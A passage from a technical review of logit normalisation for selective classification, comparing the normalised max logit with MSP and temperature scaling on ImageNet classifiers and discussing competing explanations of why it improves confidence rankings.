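4. Do this for every held-out image at several values of $p$, and keep the value with the lowest AURC. Cattelan and Silva found whole numbers from 0 to 10 sufficient.
5. Compare the winner with MSP on the same images, and go back to MSP if the new score is no better.

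Logits of 4, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1.67, so the centred logits are 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67. With $p = 2$ the norm is 2.94 and the score is 0.79. With $p = 4$ the norm is 2.48 and the score is 0.94. These scores are not probabilities. Doubling all three logits would raise MSP from 0.936 to 0.997 but leave both scores unchanged, because dividing by the norm removes the logits' overall scale.

Centring gives the same values whether the user starts from logits or from the logarithms of softmax probabilities, which helps when a service returns only the probabilities. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, and subtracting the mean removes that constant. Centring made little difference for most of the classifiers that Cattelan and Silva examined, because their mean logit was already close to zero, but it helped considerably for the few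 whose mean was not.

### One network repaired, another left alone

The table gives NAURC (lower is better) on ImageNet for EfficientNet-V2-XL and for VGG16, an older and less accurate convolutional network.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
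| Gap between the two largest logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Max logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Normalised max logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

Normalisation reduces EfficientNet-V2-XL's NAURC by about 62%. The max logit on its own is the worst score in the table, but dividing it by the norm makes it the best for this network. AUROC also improves, from 77.3 with MSP to 87.4 with the normalised max logit. VGG16 has an AUROC of 86.6 with MSP, so EfficientNet-V2-XL goes from ranking its predictions much worse than VGG16 to ranking them slightly better.

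For VGG16, no score is noticeably better than MSP, and normalisation makes the ranking slightly worse. The last step of the procedure is meant for networks like this.

### Eighty-four classifiers

Cattelan and Silva repeated the comparison for 84 classifiers. They used all the ImageNet classifiers that PyTorch provided and some from a second repository, particularly ones that Galil and colleagues had highlighted. They randomly split the 50,000 validation images into 5,000 for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Rescoring gave a considerable gain for 58 of the classifiers, but no method they tried beat MSP for the other 26.

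| Classifier | Accuracy | NAURC, MSP | NAURC, normalised max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 0.191 | 0.187 |
| MNASNet 1.0 | 73.5% | 0.183 | 0.191 |
| MNASNet 1.3 | 76.5% | 0.327 | 0.183 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 81.6% | 0.359 | 0.167 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.298 | 0.165 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 84.4% | 0.297 | 0.159 |
| ViT-H/14 | 88.6% | 0.172 | 0.149 |

Before the repair, a user sometimes had to choose between accuracy and a good ranking. WideResNet50-2 is 4.5 percentage points more accurate than DenseNet-161, but its AURC with MSP is 0.078, compared with 0.067 for DenseNet-161 (calculated from the table), so the less accurate network would be the better choice for selective classification. With the normalised max logit, WideResNet50-2 is clearly the better choice, with an AURC of 0.046 compared with 0.066 for DenseNet-161.

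After the repair, ranking all 84 classifiers by AURC gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Some of that agreement follows from how AURC is defined, but NAURC also varies much less between classifiers than before. The more accurate networks still tend to have a somewhat lower NAURC. Accuracy is also now a good guide to the coverage at which a classifier can meet a strict accuracy target, the purpose for which MSP had been most misleading.

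The normalised max logit reduced NAURC by an average of 0.069 over all 84 classifiers. Temperature scaling reduced it by 0.037 with the temperature fitted for likelihood and by 0.058 with the temperature fitted for AURC. Using the gap between the two largest logits, which needs no tuning, reduced it by 0.055. Combining normalisation with MSP keeps the score a softmax output and reduced NAURC by 0.068, practically the same as the normalised max logit, but it requires a temperature as well as $p$.

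These averages count every loss, and every gain below 0.01, as zero, which assumes that the user always knows when to go back to MSP. Wrongly keeping the normalised score on VGG16 would add 0.018 to NAURC, so this mistake does far less harm than leaving EfficientNet-V2-XL unrepaired.

### How many labelled images the repair needs

The method needs few tuning images because it has only one number to choose. With 500 images, half an image per class, the average gain was 0.067, compared with 0.069 for 5,000. The gain from temperature scaling fitted for AURC fell more, from 0.058 with 5,000 images to 0.052 with 500. On CIFAR-100, the normalised max logit came close to its best result with fewer than 100 images.

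Fixing $p$ at 5 for every classifier gave an average gain of 0.068, almost the same as choosing $p$ separately for each, but $p = 2$, the ordinary Euclidean length, gave only 0.015. A user without any labelled images could therefore set $p$ to 5 and expect a good result on a classifier known to need repair. Labelled images are mainly useful for finding out whether a classifier needs repair.

### Why temperature can change the order

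Temperature scaling also improves EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking. It can reorder predictions because it acts on all the logits and not on the confidence score alone. With a temperature $T$, the MSP of a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \hat y} e^{-(z_{\hat y} - z_j)/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term. A wider gap between the two logits then gives a higher MSP at every temperature, so changing $T$ never reorders predictions. With more classes, the sum has several terms, and changing $T$ changes some of them more than others, so the order can change.

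Take two predictions among a thousand classes. In the first, the max logit is 8 above all 999 others. In the second, one rival is only 1.5 below the max logit and the rest are so far down that they hardly count (arithmetic):

| | MSP at $T = 1$ | MSP at $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 999 distant rivals | 0.749 | 0.9999 |
| One close rival | 0.818 | 0.953 |

At the ordinary temperature, the first prediction ranks lower because 999 tiny probabilities add up to 0.251. Halving the temperature makes these probabilities negligible, while the second prediction's close rival still has a probability of nearly 5%, so the first prediction now ranks higher. As the temperature falls further, ranking by MSP approaches ranking by the gap between the two largest logits, which explains why the two scores give such similar results for EfficientNet-V2-XL.

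Large sums of small terms occur in real classifiers. In EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet, the classes ranked 100th and lower together contribute about twice as much to the sum as the second-ranked class. Cattelan and Silva found that temperature scaling reduced their combined contribution to 0.005 times that of the second-ranked class. If those hundreds of small probabilities indicate little about whether the prediction is right, removing them improves the ranking.

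### Fitting the temperature for the wrong purpose

The usual way to fit a temperature is to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out labels. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, this gives a NAURC of 0.351. Choosing the temperature by AURC instead, with the same formula and images, gives 0.196.

The two criteria penalise confident errors differently. Suppose that the predicted class beats the true class by 3 logits and no other class matters. The cross-entropy loss on this image is 3.05 at $T = 1$ and 12.0 at $T = 0.25$. The held-out images always include some errors of this kind, so the likelihood criterion penalises low temperatures. AURC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a low temperature that gives most errors a very high probability is acceptable as long as correct predictions rank higher still. The best temperatures for ranking were generally between 0 and 1.

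Fitting the temperature for AURC leaves the classifiers poorly calibrated. On the ImageNet classifiers, Cattelan and Silva report an ECE of 13.1% for plain MSP, 3.0% with the temperature fitted for likelihood and 10.4% with the temperature fitted for AURC. A user who needs both a probability and a ranking can compute a separate number for each from the same logits.

This also helps to explain why reports on temperature scaling conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that it slightly lowered AUROC on CIFAR, whereas Galil and colleagues found that it helped some ImageNet classifiers and harmed others. Calibration sets the temperature above 1 for an overconfident network, which gives small probabilities more weight, and below 1 for an underconfident one, which moves it towards the better ranking. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, however, the temperature chosen by likelihood is still far too high to reach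 that ranking.

### Can a rescaling fix the ranking at all?

Rabanser and Papernot are much less optimistic about temperature scaling. They list it among the methods that can do little to close the gap between a real classifier's ranking and a perfect one. They point out that the order of any two predictions can change only at isolated temperatures where the two sums in the MSP formula are equal, and infer that such swaps affect vanishingly few inputs.

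The first statement is correct, but the inference doesn't follow from it. In the example above, the two predictions have equal MSP only at a temperature of about 0.94, and their order is reversed at every lower temperature. The number of reversals therefore depends on how many pairs have equal MSP at a temperature between 1 and the chosen one. EfficientNet-V2-XL must have a great many such pairs, since its NAURC falls by more than half.

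Rabanser and Papernot's experiments are still sound evidence about a different kind of network. They trained three networks on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy and found that temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the ranking nearly unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking most. These networks resemble VGG16 more than EfficientNet-V2-XL, because MSP already uses most of the information about errors in their logits. Rabanser and Papernot also fitted the temperature for calibration, which is the less effective choice for ranking.

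Logit normalisation affects only one of their five sources of loss, the ranking error. It leaves every prediction unchanged, so it can't correct a mistake, make up for a network that is too small or resolve an ambiguous label. They recommend reducing the ranking error with scores that use richer information, such as internal features or several networks. But the results of normalisation show that the logits alone can hold enough information when the problem is how MSP summarises them.

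They also suggest testing whether a ranking can improve by training a second model to predict the network's errors from the input or the network's features. If it predicts errors no better than the network's own confidence does, the ranking has little room to improve. Their theorem bounds the ranking error at every coverage by the second model's advantage, but the proof omits a factor of 1/coverage. The guarantee is therefore weaker than they state when coverage is low, which is when a cautious user would most want it.

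### New photographs and damaged ones

A repair tuned on one set of images might fail on others, so Cattelan and Silva took the values of $p$ they had chosen on ordinary ImageNet images and tested them on two other datasets. ImageNetV2 is a new collection of photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure. ImageNet-C applies fifteen kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to ImageNet's validation images.

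The classifiers that gained most on ImageNet also gained most on ImageNetV2. Their figures for a ResNet-50 show what this is worth to a user. The network has an accuracy of 80.84% on the original images and 69.77% on ImageNetV2. To get back to 80.84% on the images it accepts, it must reject some of them:

| Test images | Accuracy on all images | Coverage, MSP | Coverage, temperature fitted for AURC | Coverage, normalised max logit |
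|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.77% | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, second of five levels of damage | 58.90% | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

Normalisation helps modestly on ImageNetV2 and more on the damaged images. These targets allow nearly one in five accepted predictions to be wrong, so the table provides little evidence of how much normalisation would help a user who needs an error rate of 1% or 2% under such conditions.

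NAURC got worse for every classifier on ImageNetV2, even with normalisation. Cattelan and Silva attribute this to the drop in accuracy. Less accurate classifiers also tend to have a higher NAURC on ordinary images, and the results on shifted images follow the same trend. The repaired score therefore gets worse on new images about as much as the drop in accuracy would predict.

### A rival that uses the network's features

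The most recent competing method uses the features that feed the last layer as well as the logits. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) argue that MSP misses errors in which the features look unusual for the predicted class. Their score, CANARY, first removes from an image's features the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most. It then measures the distance from what remains to the hundredth nearest remainder among training images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with MSP using a single weight tuned on validation images.

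Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers, each on 77 sets of damaged or unusual images. CANARY matched or improved on MSP's E-AURC in 382 of 385 cases and was negligibly worse in the other three. The improvement was largest where MSP performed worst. Average E-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, fell from 87.5 to 78.0 for EfficientNet-B4, from 61.4 to 56.9 for ConvNeXt-B and from 58.2 to 57.8 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

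A comparison of two versions of ViT-B/16 supports the link between CANARY's gains and MSP's quality. The versions had the same architecture and pretraining but different fine-tuning, and MSP's AUROC on ordinary images was 87.8 for the first and 86.5 for the second. On the shifted images, CANARY added 0.08 points to the first and 0.42 to the second. CANARY also raised AUROC from 85.19 to 85.38 on DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, but an older method that combines MSP with the size of the features reached 85.50.

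Shin and Kim claim that no score computed from the logits consistently beats MSP. The nineteen scores they compared with MSP include the plain max logit and the energy score, but not the normalised max logit, which is the score that casts the most doubt on their claim. On ordinary ImageNet images, normalisation lowered the NAURC of an EfficientNet-B4 by 45%, while CANARY lowered E-AURC by 11% on shifted images. The test images differ and the trained weights may too, so these percentages don't show which score is better.

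Their theoretical argument does not rule out logit scores either. They note that MSP reduces the 768 feature dimensions of ViT-B/16 to one number and so ignores small changes in 767 directions, but they acknowledge that a last layer with a thousand outputs can preserve all 768 dimensions in the logits. A score that uses the logits differently may therefore be able to use the information that MSP discards. CANARY needs the stored features of the training images, about 0.6 GB for ViT-B/16, whereas the normalised max logit needs one value of $p$.

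### Normalising during training is a different method

Hongxin Wei and colleagues proposed a training method in 2022 that has a similar name and also normalises the logits. Like Mukhoti and colleagues, they trace overconfidence to the growth of the logits on training images that the network already classifies correctly. They therefore divide the logits by their 2-norm before computing the loss, so that scaling up the logits no longer lowers it.

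LogitNorm is a training method meant to improve calibration and the detection of inputs from unknown classes. The trained network uses ordinary MSP, without normalisation, as its confidence score. LogitNorm made error detection worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but that result is not evidence against normalising the logits of a finished network. LogitNorm changes the weights the network learns, whereas the repair keeps the weights and changes the confidence score.

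Cattelan and Silva borrowed the idea with a similar explanation in mind. They expected logit vectors with very large norms to mark regions where the network had become overconfident, so dividing by the norm would penalise likely errors. Their results contradicted this. Classifiers that gave many predictions an MSP above 0.999 mostly ranked their predictions well already and gained nothing. The large gains came from classifiers with fewer such predictions, and EfficientNet-V2-XL and WideResNet50-2 were underconfident on average.

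### What the training recipes can and cannot show

Underconfidence suggests that a model was trained on softened labels. Cattelan and Silva suspect label smoothing and mixup but do not test either. Label smoothing is a plausible cause, since Xia and colleagues found that many models that ranked their predictions poorly had been trained with it, and showed in controlled runs that it worsens the ranking.

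The MNASNet models among the 84 classifiers give a further hint that training matters more than architecture. These small networks share the same design but differ in width. With MSP, the version with width 1.0 ranks its predictions well, but the versions with widths 0.75 and 1.3 rank theirs poorly, with NAURCs of 0.306 and 0.327. A fault in the design would probably affect the middle width too, so it is more likely that the developers trained these versions differently.

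But training recipes differ in many ways at once. The ResNet-50 that Cattelan and Silva downloaded has 80.84% accuracy and a NAURC of 0.32 with MSP, while Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 76.14% accuracy after ordinary training. Label smoothing added only half a percentage point to a ResNet-50's accuracy in the MaxSup experiments, so it can't account for most of this difference. The downloaded network's recipe must have included other changes, any of which could also have affected the ranking. EfficientNet-V2-XL is hard to interpret for the same reason, because it was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, and then fine-tuned on the usual thousand classes.

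If logit normalisation improves a downloaded classifier, that does not show that its developers used label smoothing. Cattelan and Silva trained a VGG19 on CIFAR-100 with cross-entropy, and the settings they list include neither label smoothing nor mixup. The normalised max logit still gave the best risk-coverage curve of the scores they compared.

The strong rankers that Galil and colleagues list as label-smoothed are just as hard to interpret. Xia and colleagues could not confirm that these networks were trained with label smoothing. Even if they were, they might have ranked their predictions better without it, and the only way to find out would be to retrain them with smoothing turned off.

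## When and why logit normalisation works

Xia and colleagues tested whether logit normalisation repairs the damage from label smoothing by applying it to the networks from their controlled runs. They chose $p$ on the validation images and compared the normalised max logit with MSP on the remaining images.

Logit normalisation brought the risk-coverage curves of the label-smoothed networks close to those of the cross-entropy networks, but it barely improved the cross-entropy networks. The results are curves without AURC values, so it is hard to say exactly how much of the lost performance normalisation recovers. The contrast is still strong evidence that normalisation corrects harm done by label smoothing, since only the training labels differ between the two groups.

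After logit normalisation, the smoothed network still has high confidence in mislabelled regions in some of the Cityscapes scenes that Xia and colleagues show. No score computed from the logits can separate a wrongly labelled pixel from a correctly labelled one if their logits are almost the same.

### Small logits in underconfident networks

Cattelan and Silva explain the gain by one form of underconfidence, in which a network gives too much probability to the many classes it ranks lowest. Their argument starts by rewriting the normalised score. If $z_1 \ge z_2 \ge \dots \ge z_K$ are the centred logits in order, then

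$$s_p(\mathbf{z}) = \left(1 + \left|\frac{z_2}{z_1}\right|^p + \sum_{j=3}^{K}\left|\frac{z_j}{z_1}\right|^p\right)^{-1/p}.$$

Suppose the largest logit is 8 and another class has a logit of 0.8. At $p = 5$, that class adds $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ to the sum, and a thousand such classes add 0.01. In the corresponding sum for MSP, each adds $e^{-7.2}$, or about 0.00075, and a thousand add 0.75. Such classes therefore barely affect the normalised logit, although together they can lower MSP a great deal.

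This works only if the exponent $p$ is large enough. Suppose the two largest of a thousand logits are 8 and 6, and half of the others are 1 and half are −1. The 2-norm is then 33.1, compared with 31.6 without the two largest logits. Since the norm hardly depends on the top classes, the score at $p = 2$ is close to a fixed multiple of the max logit, which ranks predictions badly. At $p = 5$, the 998 small logits contribute only 998 to the sum of the absolute logits' fifth powers, which is 41,542. This fits the results of Cattelan and Silva, who measured a small average gain at $p = 2$ and a much larger one at $p = 5$.

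They also show that normalisation is closely related to temperature scaling. MSP at temperature $T$ satisfies

$$\text{MSP}(\mathbf{z}/T)^T = \frac{e^{z_1}}{\left(\sum_j \left(e^{z_j}\right)^{1/T}\right)^{T}}.$$

The right-hand side is the normalised maximum of the numbers $e^{z_j}$, with $p = 1/T$. Raising MSP to the power $T$ does not change the order of predictions, so a high $p$ and a low temperature have similar effects, although normalisation acts on the logits rather than their exponentials. This similarity helps to explain why the classifiers that gained from one method generally gained from the other.

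Removing the small logits does not fully explain why normalisation works for EfficientNet-B3. Normalisation reduces the combined contribution of the classes ranked 100th and lower to 0.024 times that of the second-ranked class. Temperature scaling removes even more of this tail, but it lowers NAURC only from 0.255 to 0.181, whereas normalisation lowers it to 0.166. Cattelan and Silva argue that a temperature low enough to eliminate the smallest logits also suppresses some larger ones, which may contain useful information. Still, temperature scaling achieves about 84% of normalisation's gain (calculated), so most of the improvement for this network does not require normalisation.

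### High max logits at equal MSP

Xia and colleagues object that this account does not explain why correct and wrong predictions are affected differently. If a network gives too much probability to unlikely classes whether it is right or wrong, removing that probability might raise confidence in all predictions without improving their ranking.

Their own explanation is that label smoothing suppresses the max logit unevenly, which tends to leave a smoothed network's errors with higher max logits than its correct predictions at the same MSP. Normalisation lowers the score of predictions whose max logit is high for their MSP, so likely errors move down the ranking. The cross-entropy ResNet-50 shows hardly any such difference in max logits, which explains why it benefits little from normalisation.

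Cattelan and Silva had dropped a similar idea after finding that the most confident networks gained nothing from logit normalisation. That finding does not refute Xia and colleagues, because Cattelan and Silva compared whole networks by their overall confidence, while Xia and colleagues compare predictions with equal MSP within one network. A network can be underconfident on average and still have higher max logits on its errors than on correct predictions with the same MSP.

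A high max logit can indicate an error only when predictions with equal MSP are compared. On its own, the max logit has an AUROC of 63.5 for EfficientNet-V2-XL, so a high value is still a weak sign that a prediction is correct.

### Adding a constant to every logit

Xia and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem about the score without centring. If all the logits are positive and not all equal, adding the same positive constant $c$ to each leaves MSP unchanged but lowers the max logit divided by the p-norm.

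The reason is visible once everything is divided by the largest logit. The score then depends only on the ratios $z_k/z_{\max}$, and adding $c$ changes each ratio to

$$\frac{z_k + c}{z_{\max} + c}.$$

For any class below the top one, this ratio moves closer to 1 as $c$ grows, so the norm grows relative to the max logit and the score falls. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 and $p = 2$, the score is 0.913. Adding 1 to each logit lowers the score to 0.857, while MSP stays at 0.936.

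The theorem does not cover the centred version of the method, because it requires all the logits to be positive and centred logits add up to zero. Centring subtracts the mean, which removes any constant that the network might have added, so the constant cannot affect the centred score. Both sets of logits become 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67, with a score of 0.79. When some logits are negative, adding a constant can even raise the score. Adding 0.5 to each of these centred logits raises it from 0.79 to 0.92, because the two negative logits move closer to zero.

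Xia and colleagues acknowledge the problem but respond that, in practice, when the max logit is higher, only the few largest logits are higher and the great majority do not change. The mean of a thousand logits then barely changes, so centring preserves almost all of the difference in max logit.

### Two predictions with the same MSP

The following calculation shows why logit normalisation works. A network makes two predictions over a thousand classes. Prediction A has top logits of 8 and 6, prediction B has top logits of 10 and 9.145, and the other 998 logits are 0 in both.

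| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Top two logits | 8 and 6 | 10 and 9.145 |
| MSP | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Probability of the second class | 0.092 | 0.289 |
| Combined probability of the other 998 | 0.228 | 0.031 |
| Normalised max logit, $p = 5$ | 0.958 | 0.906 |
| MSP at $T = 0.5$ | 0.982 | 0.847 |

The mean logit is 0.014 for A and 0.019 for B, so centring leaves the normalised scores unchanged to three decimal places. The scores differ because the second class's logit is 75% of the largest in A and 91% in B. Raised to the power $p = 5$, these ratios add 0.24 to the sum for A and 0.64 for B.

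If the largest logit rises while the 998 logits outside the top two stay at zero, those 998 classes lose probability. MSP would then rise unless the second class gained the probability they lost. B could therefore have a higher max logit only if its second-largest logit was closer to the largest, and the same is true whenever MSP and the tail logits are fixed.

Both explanations describe this example correctly. In Cattelan and Silva's explanation, normalisation discounts the 998 unlikely classes that hold nearly 23% of A's probability. In Xia and colleagues' explanation, it penalises B's max logit, which is high for its MSP. Only the relative order matters for rejection, so raising A has the same effect as lowering B. A lower temperature shifts the predictions the same way, although MSP depends only on the gaps between logits.

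Both accounts can therefore be true. Cattelan and Silva show which patterns of logits the new score favours, while Xia and colleagues offer a reason why, after label smoothing, those patterns should belong more often to correct predictions. The objection from Xia and colleagues is fair, since the arithmetic of A and B gives no reason to think A is more likely to be right.

The smoothed labels suggest a link between the accounts, though this is an inference from the two papers and neither tests it. A network that fits a smoothed ImageNet label well produces the pattern of prediction A, in which no other class comes close to the top one and a large tail of probability is spread evenly over the rest. The tail is then a sign that training succeeded on similar images, but it lowers MSP just as much as real doubt between two classes would. Errors more often involve a competing class that the network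 has failed to separate from the true one.

Normalisation goes slightly further than a single low temperature. When a softmax follows it, dividing by the norm gives each prediction its own temperature, proportional to the norm of its logits. The 5-norm is 8.35 for A and 11.04 for B. With a constant of proportionality of 0.06, A has a temperature of 0.50 and an MSP of 0.982, as before, but B has a temperature of 0.66 and an MSP of 0.784 instead of 0.847. The prediction with the higher logits loses more confidence. This may partly explain why normalisation improves on temperature scaling for networks such as EfficientNet-B3.

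### Two classes, and networks trained with cross-entropy

Centred logit normalisation can repair the ranking only when there are more than two classes. With two, the centred logits are always equal and opposite, such as 1.5 and −1.5. The normalised max logit is then $2^{-1/p}$ for every input, so it can't be used to rank predictions. The tests on tabular data and film reviews all had two classes, so neither centred normalisation nor temperature scaling could have repaired the ranking there.

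Cattelan and Silva give a separate reason why networks trained for likelihood should gain little from logit normalisation. If dividing all the logits by a constant brought such a network closer to the true class probabilities, it could have learned that scale during training. However, developers often tune modern classifiers for accuracy, and a network with high accuracy may be far from the best likelihood on new images.

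In their own experiments, logit normalisation still helped two networks that they had trained with cross-entropy, the VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and an EfficientNet-V2-XL fine-tuned for 100 epochs on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds. They tuned $p$ on 500 images held out from training and found considerable gains, especially at low risk.

The second result is easier to reconcile with the controlled runs because the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and its features may have kept some effect of the original training. The VGG19 result is harder to attribute to softened labels because the network's published settings mention none. Its errors may happen to have closer competing classes at equal MSP for another reason, such as overfitting. Comparing this network's max logits as Xia and colleagues did would show whether their explanation extends beyond label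 smoothing.

### A better order without better calibration

The normalised max logit is not a probability, though it is easy to mistake for one because it lies between 0 and 1 for centred logits. If two classes tie for first place with high logits and all the others are near zero, the softmax gives each of the two about 0.5, but the normalised score at $p = 5$ is 0.87.

Applying a softmax to the normalised logits produces valid probabilities, but they are not well calibrated. Cattelan and Silva report an ECE of 10.8% for this version on ImageNet classifiers, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Plain MSP has an ECE of 13.1%, so the improvement is well within one standard deviation.

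Underconfident networks can also become overconfident after normalisation with a softmax. These figures suggest that logit normalisation helps almost entirely by improving the ranking, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as a way to reduce the calibration problems of label smoothing.

A user who also wants a probability can fit a curve that maps the normalised score to the observed accuracy on held-out images. If the curve is strictly increasing, it preserves the improved ranking.

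### Expectations for mixup and focal loss

Neither Cattelan and Silva nor Xia and colleagues normalised the logits of a network trained with mixup alone or focal loss alone, so the claims that follow are predictions.

Both explanations suggest that logit normalisation should help after mixup. If the mixed label's uneven push on the max logit carries over from blends to clean images, errors should have higher max logits at equal MSP, as they do after label smoothing. Mixup can also create the large tail that Cattelan and Silva describe. When one image is nearly invisible in a blend, the network can't identify its class, so it minimises its expected loss by spreading the remaining probability over many classes. Networks trained with RegMixup should gain less, since they are also trained on clean images with one-hot labels. Mixup's harm varied between datasets and networks, so the benefit of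 logit normalisation would probably vary too.

The two explanations differ in what they imply for focal loss. For the two earlier images with logits of 4, 1 and 0, one predicted correctly and one wrongly, focal loss at $\gamma = 2$ adds a downward push on the max logit, relative to cross-entropy, of 0.06 for the correct prediction and 0.17 for the wrong one (arithmetic). Label smoothing adds a downward push for the correct prediction and a slight upward push for the wrong one. By the reasoning of Xia and colleagues, a focal-loss network's errors should not have unusually high max logits, and normalisation should help it little.

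Cattelan and Silva's account makes a gain more plausible, because the ideal focal-loss model gives too much probability to unlikely classes. In the earlier five-class example, the prediction with a true probability of 0.62 ranked below the one with 0.60. Halving the temperature raises the first prediction's confidence from 0.469 to 0.757 and the second's from 0.538 to 0.576. This puts the two in the right order but makes the gap between them far too wide, so the same correction could reverse other pairs that were already in the right order.

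Any gain from logit normalisation for focal loss would have to be small, because focal loss does little harm to the ranking. CIFAR-10 would be a poor test because its ten classes leave only a short tail to discount. ImageNet would be better, with networks trained on the same schedule using cross-entropy, mixup or focal loss, all without label smoothing.
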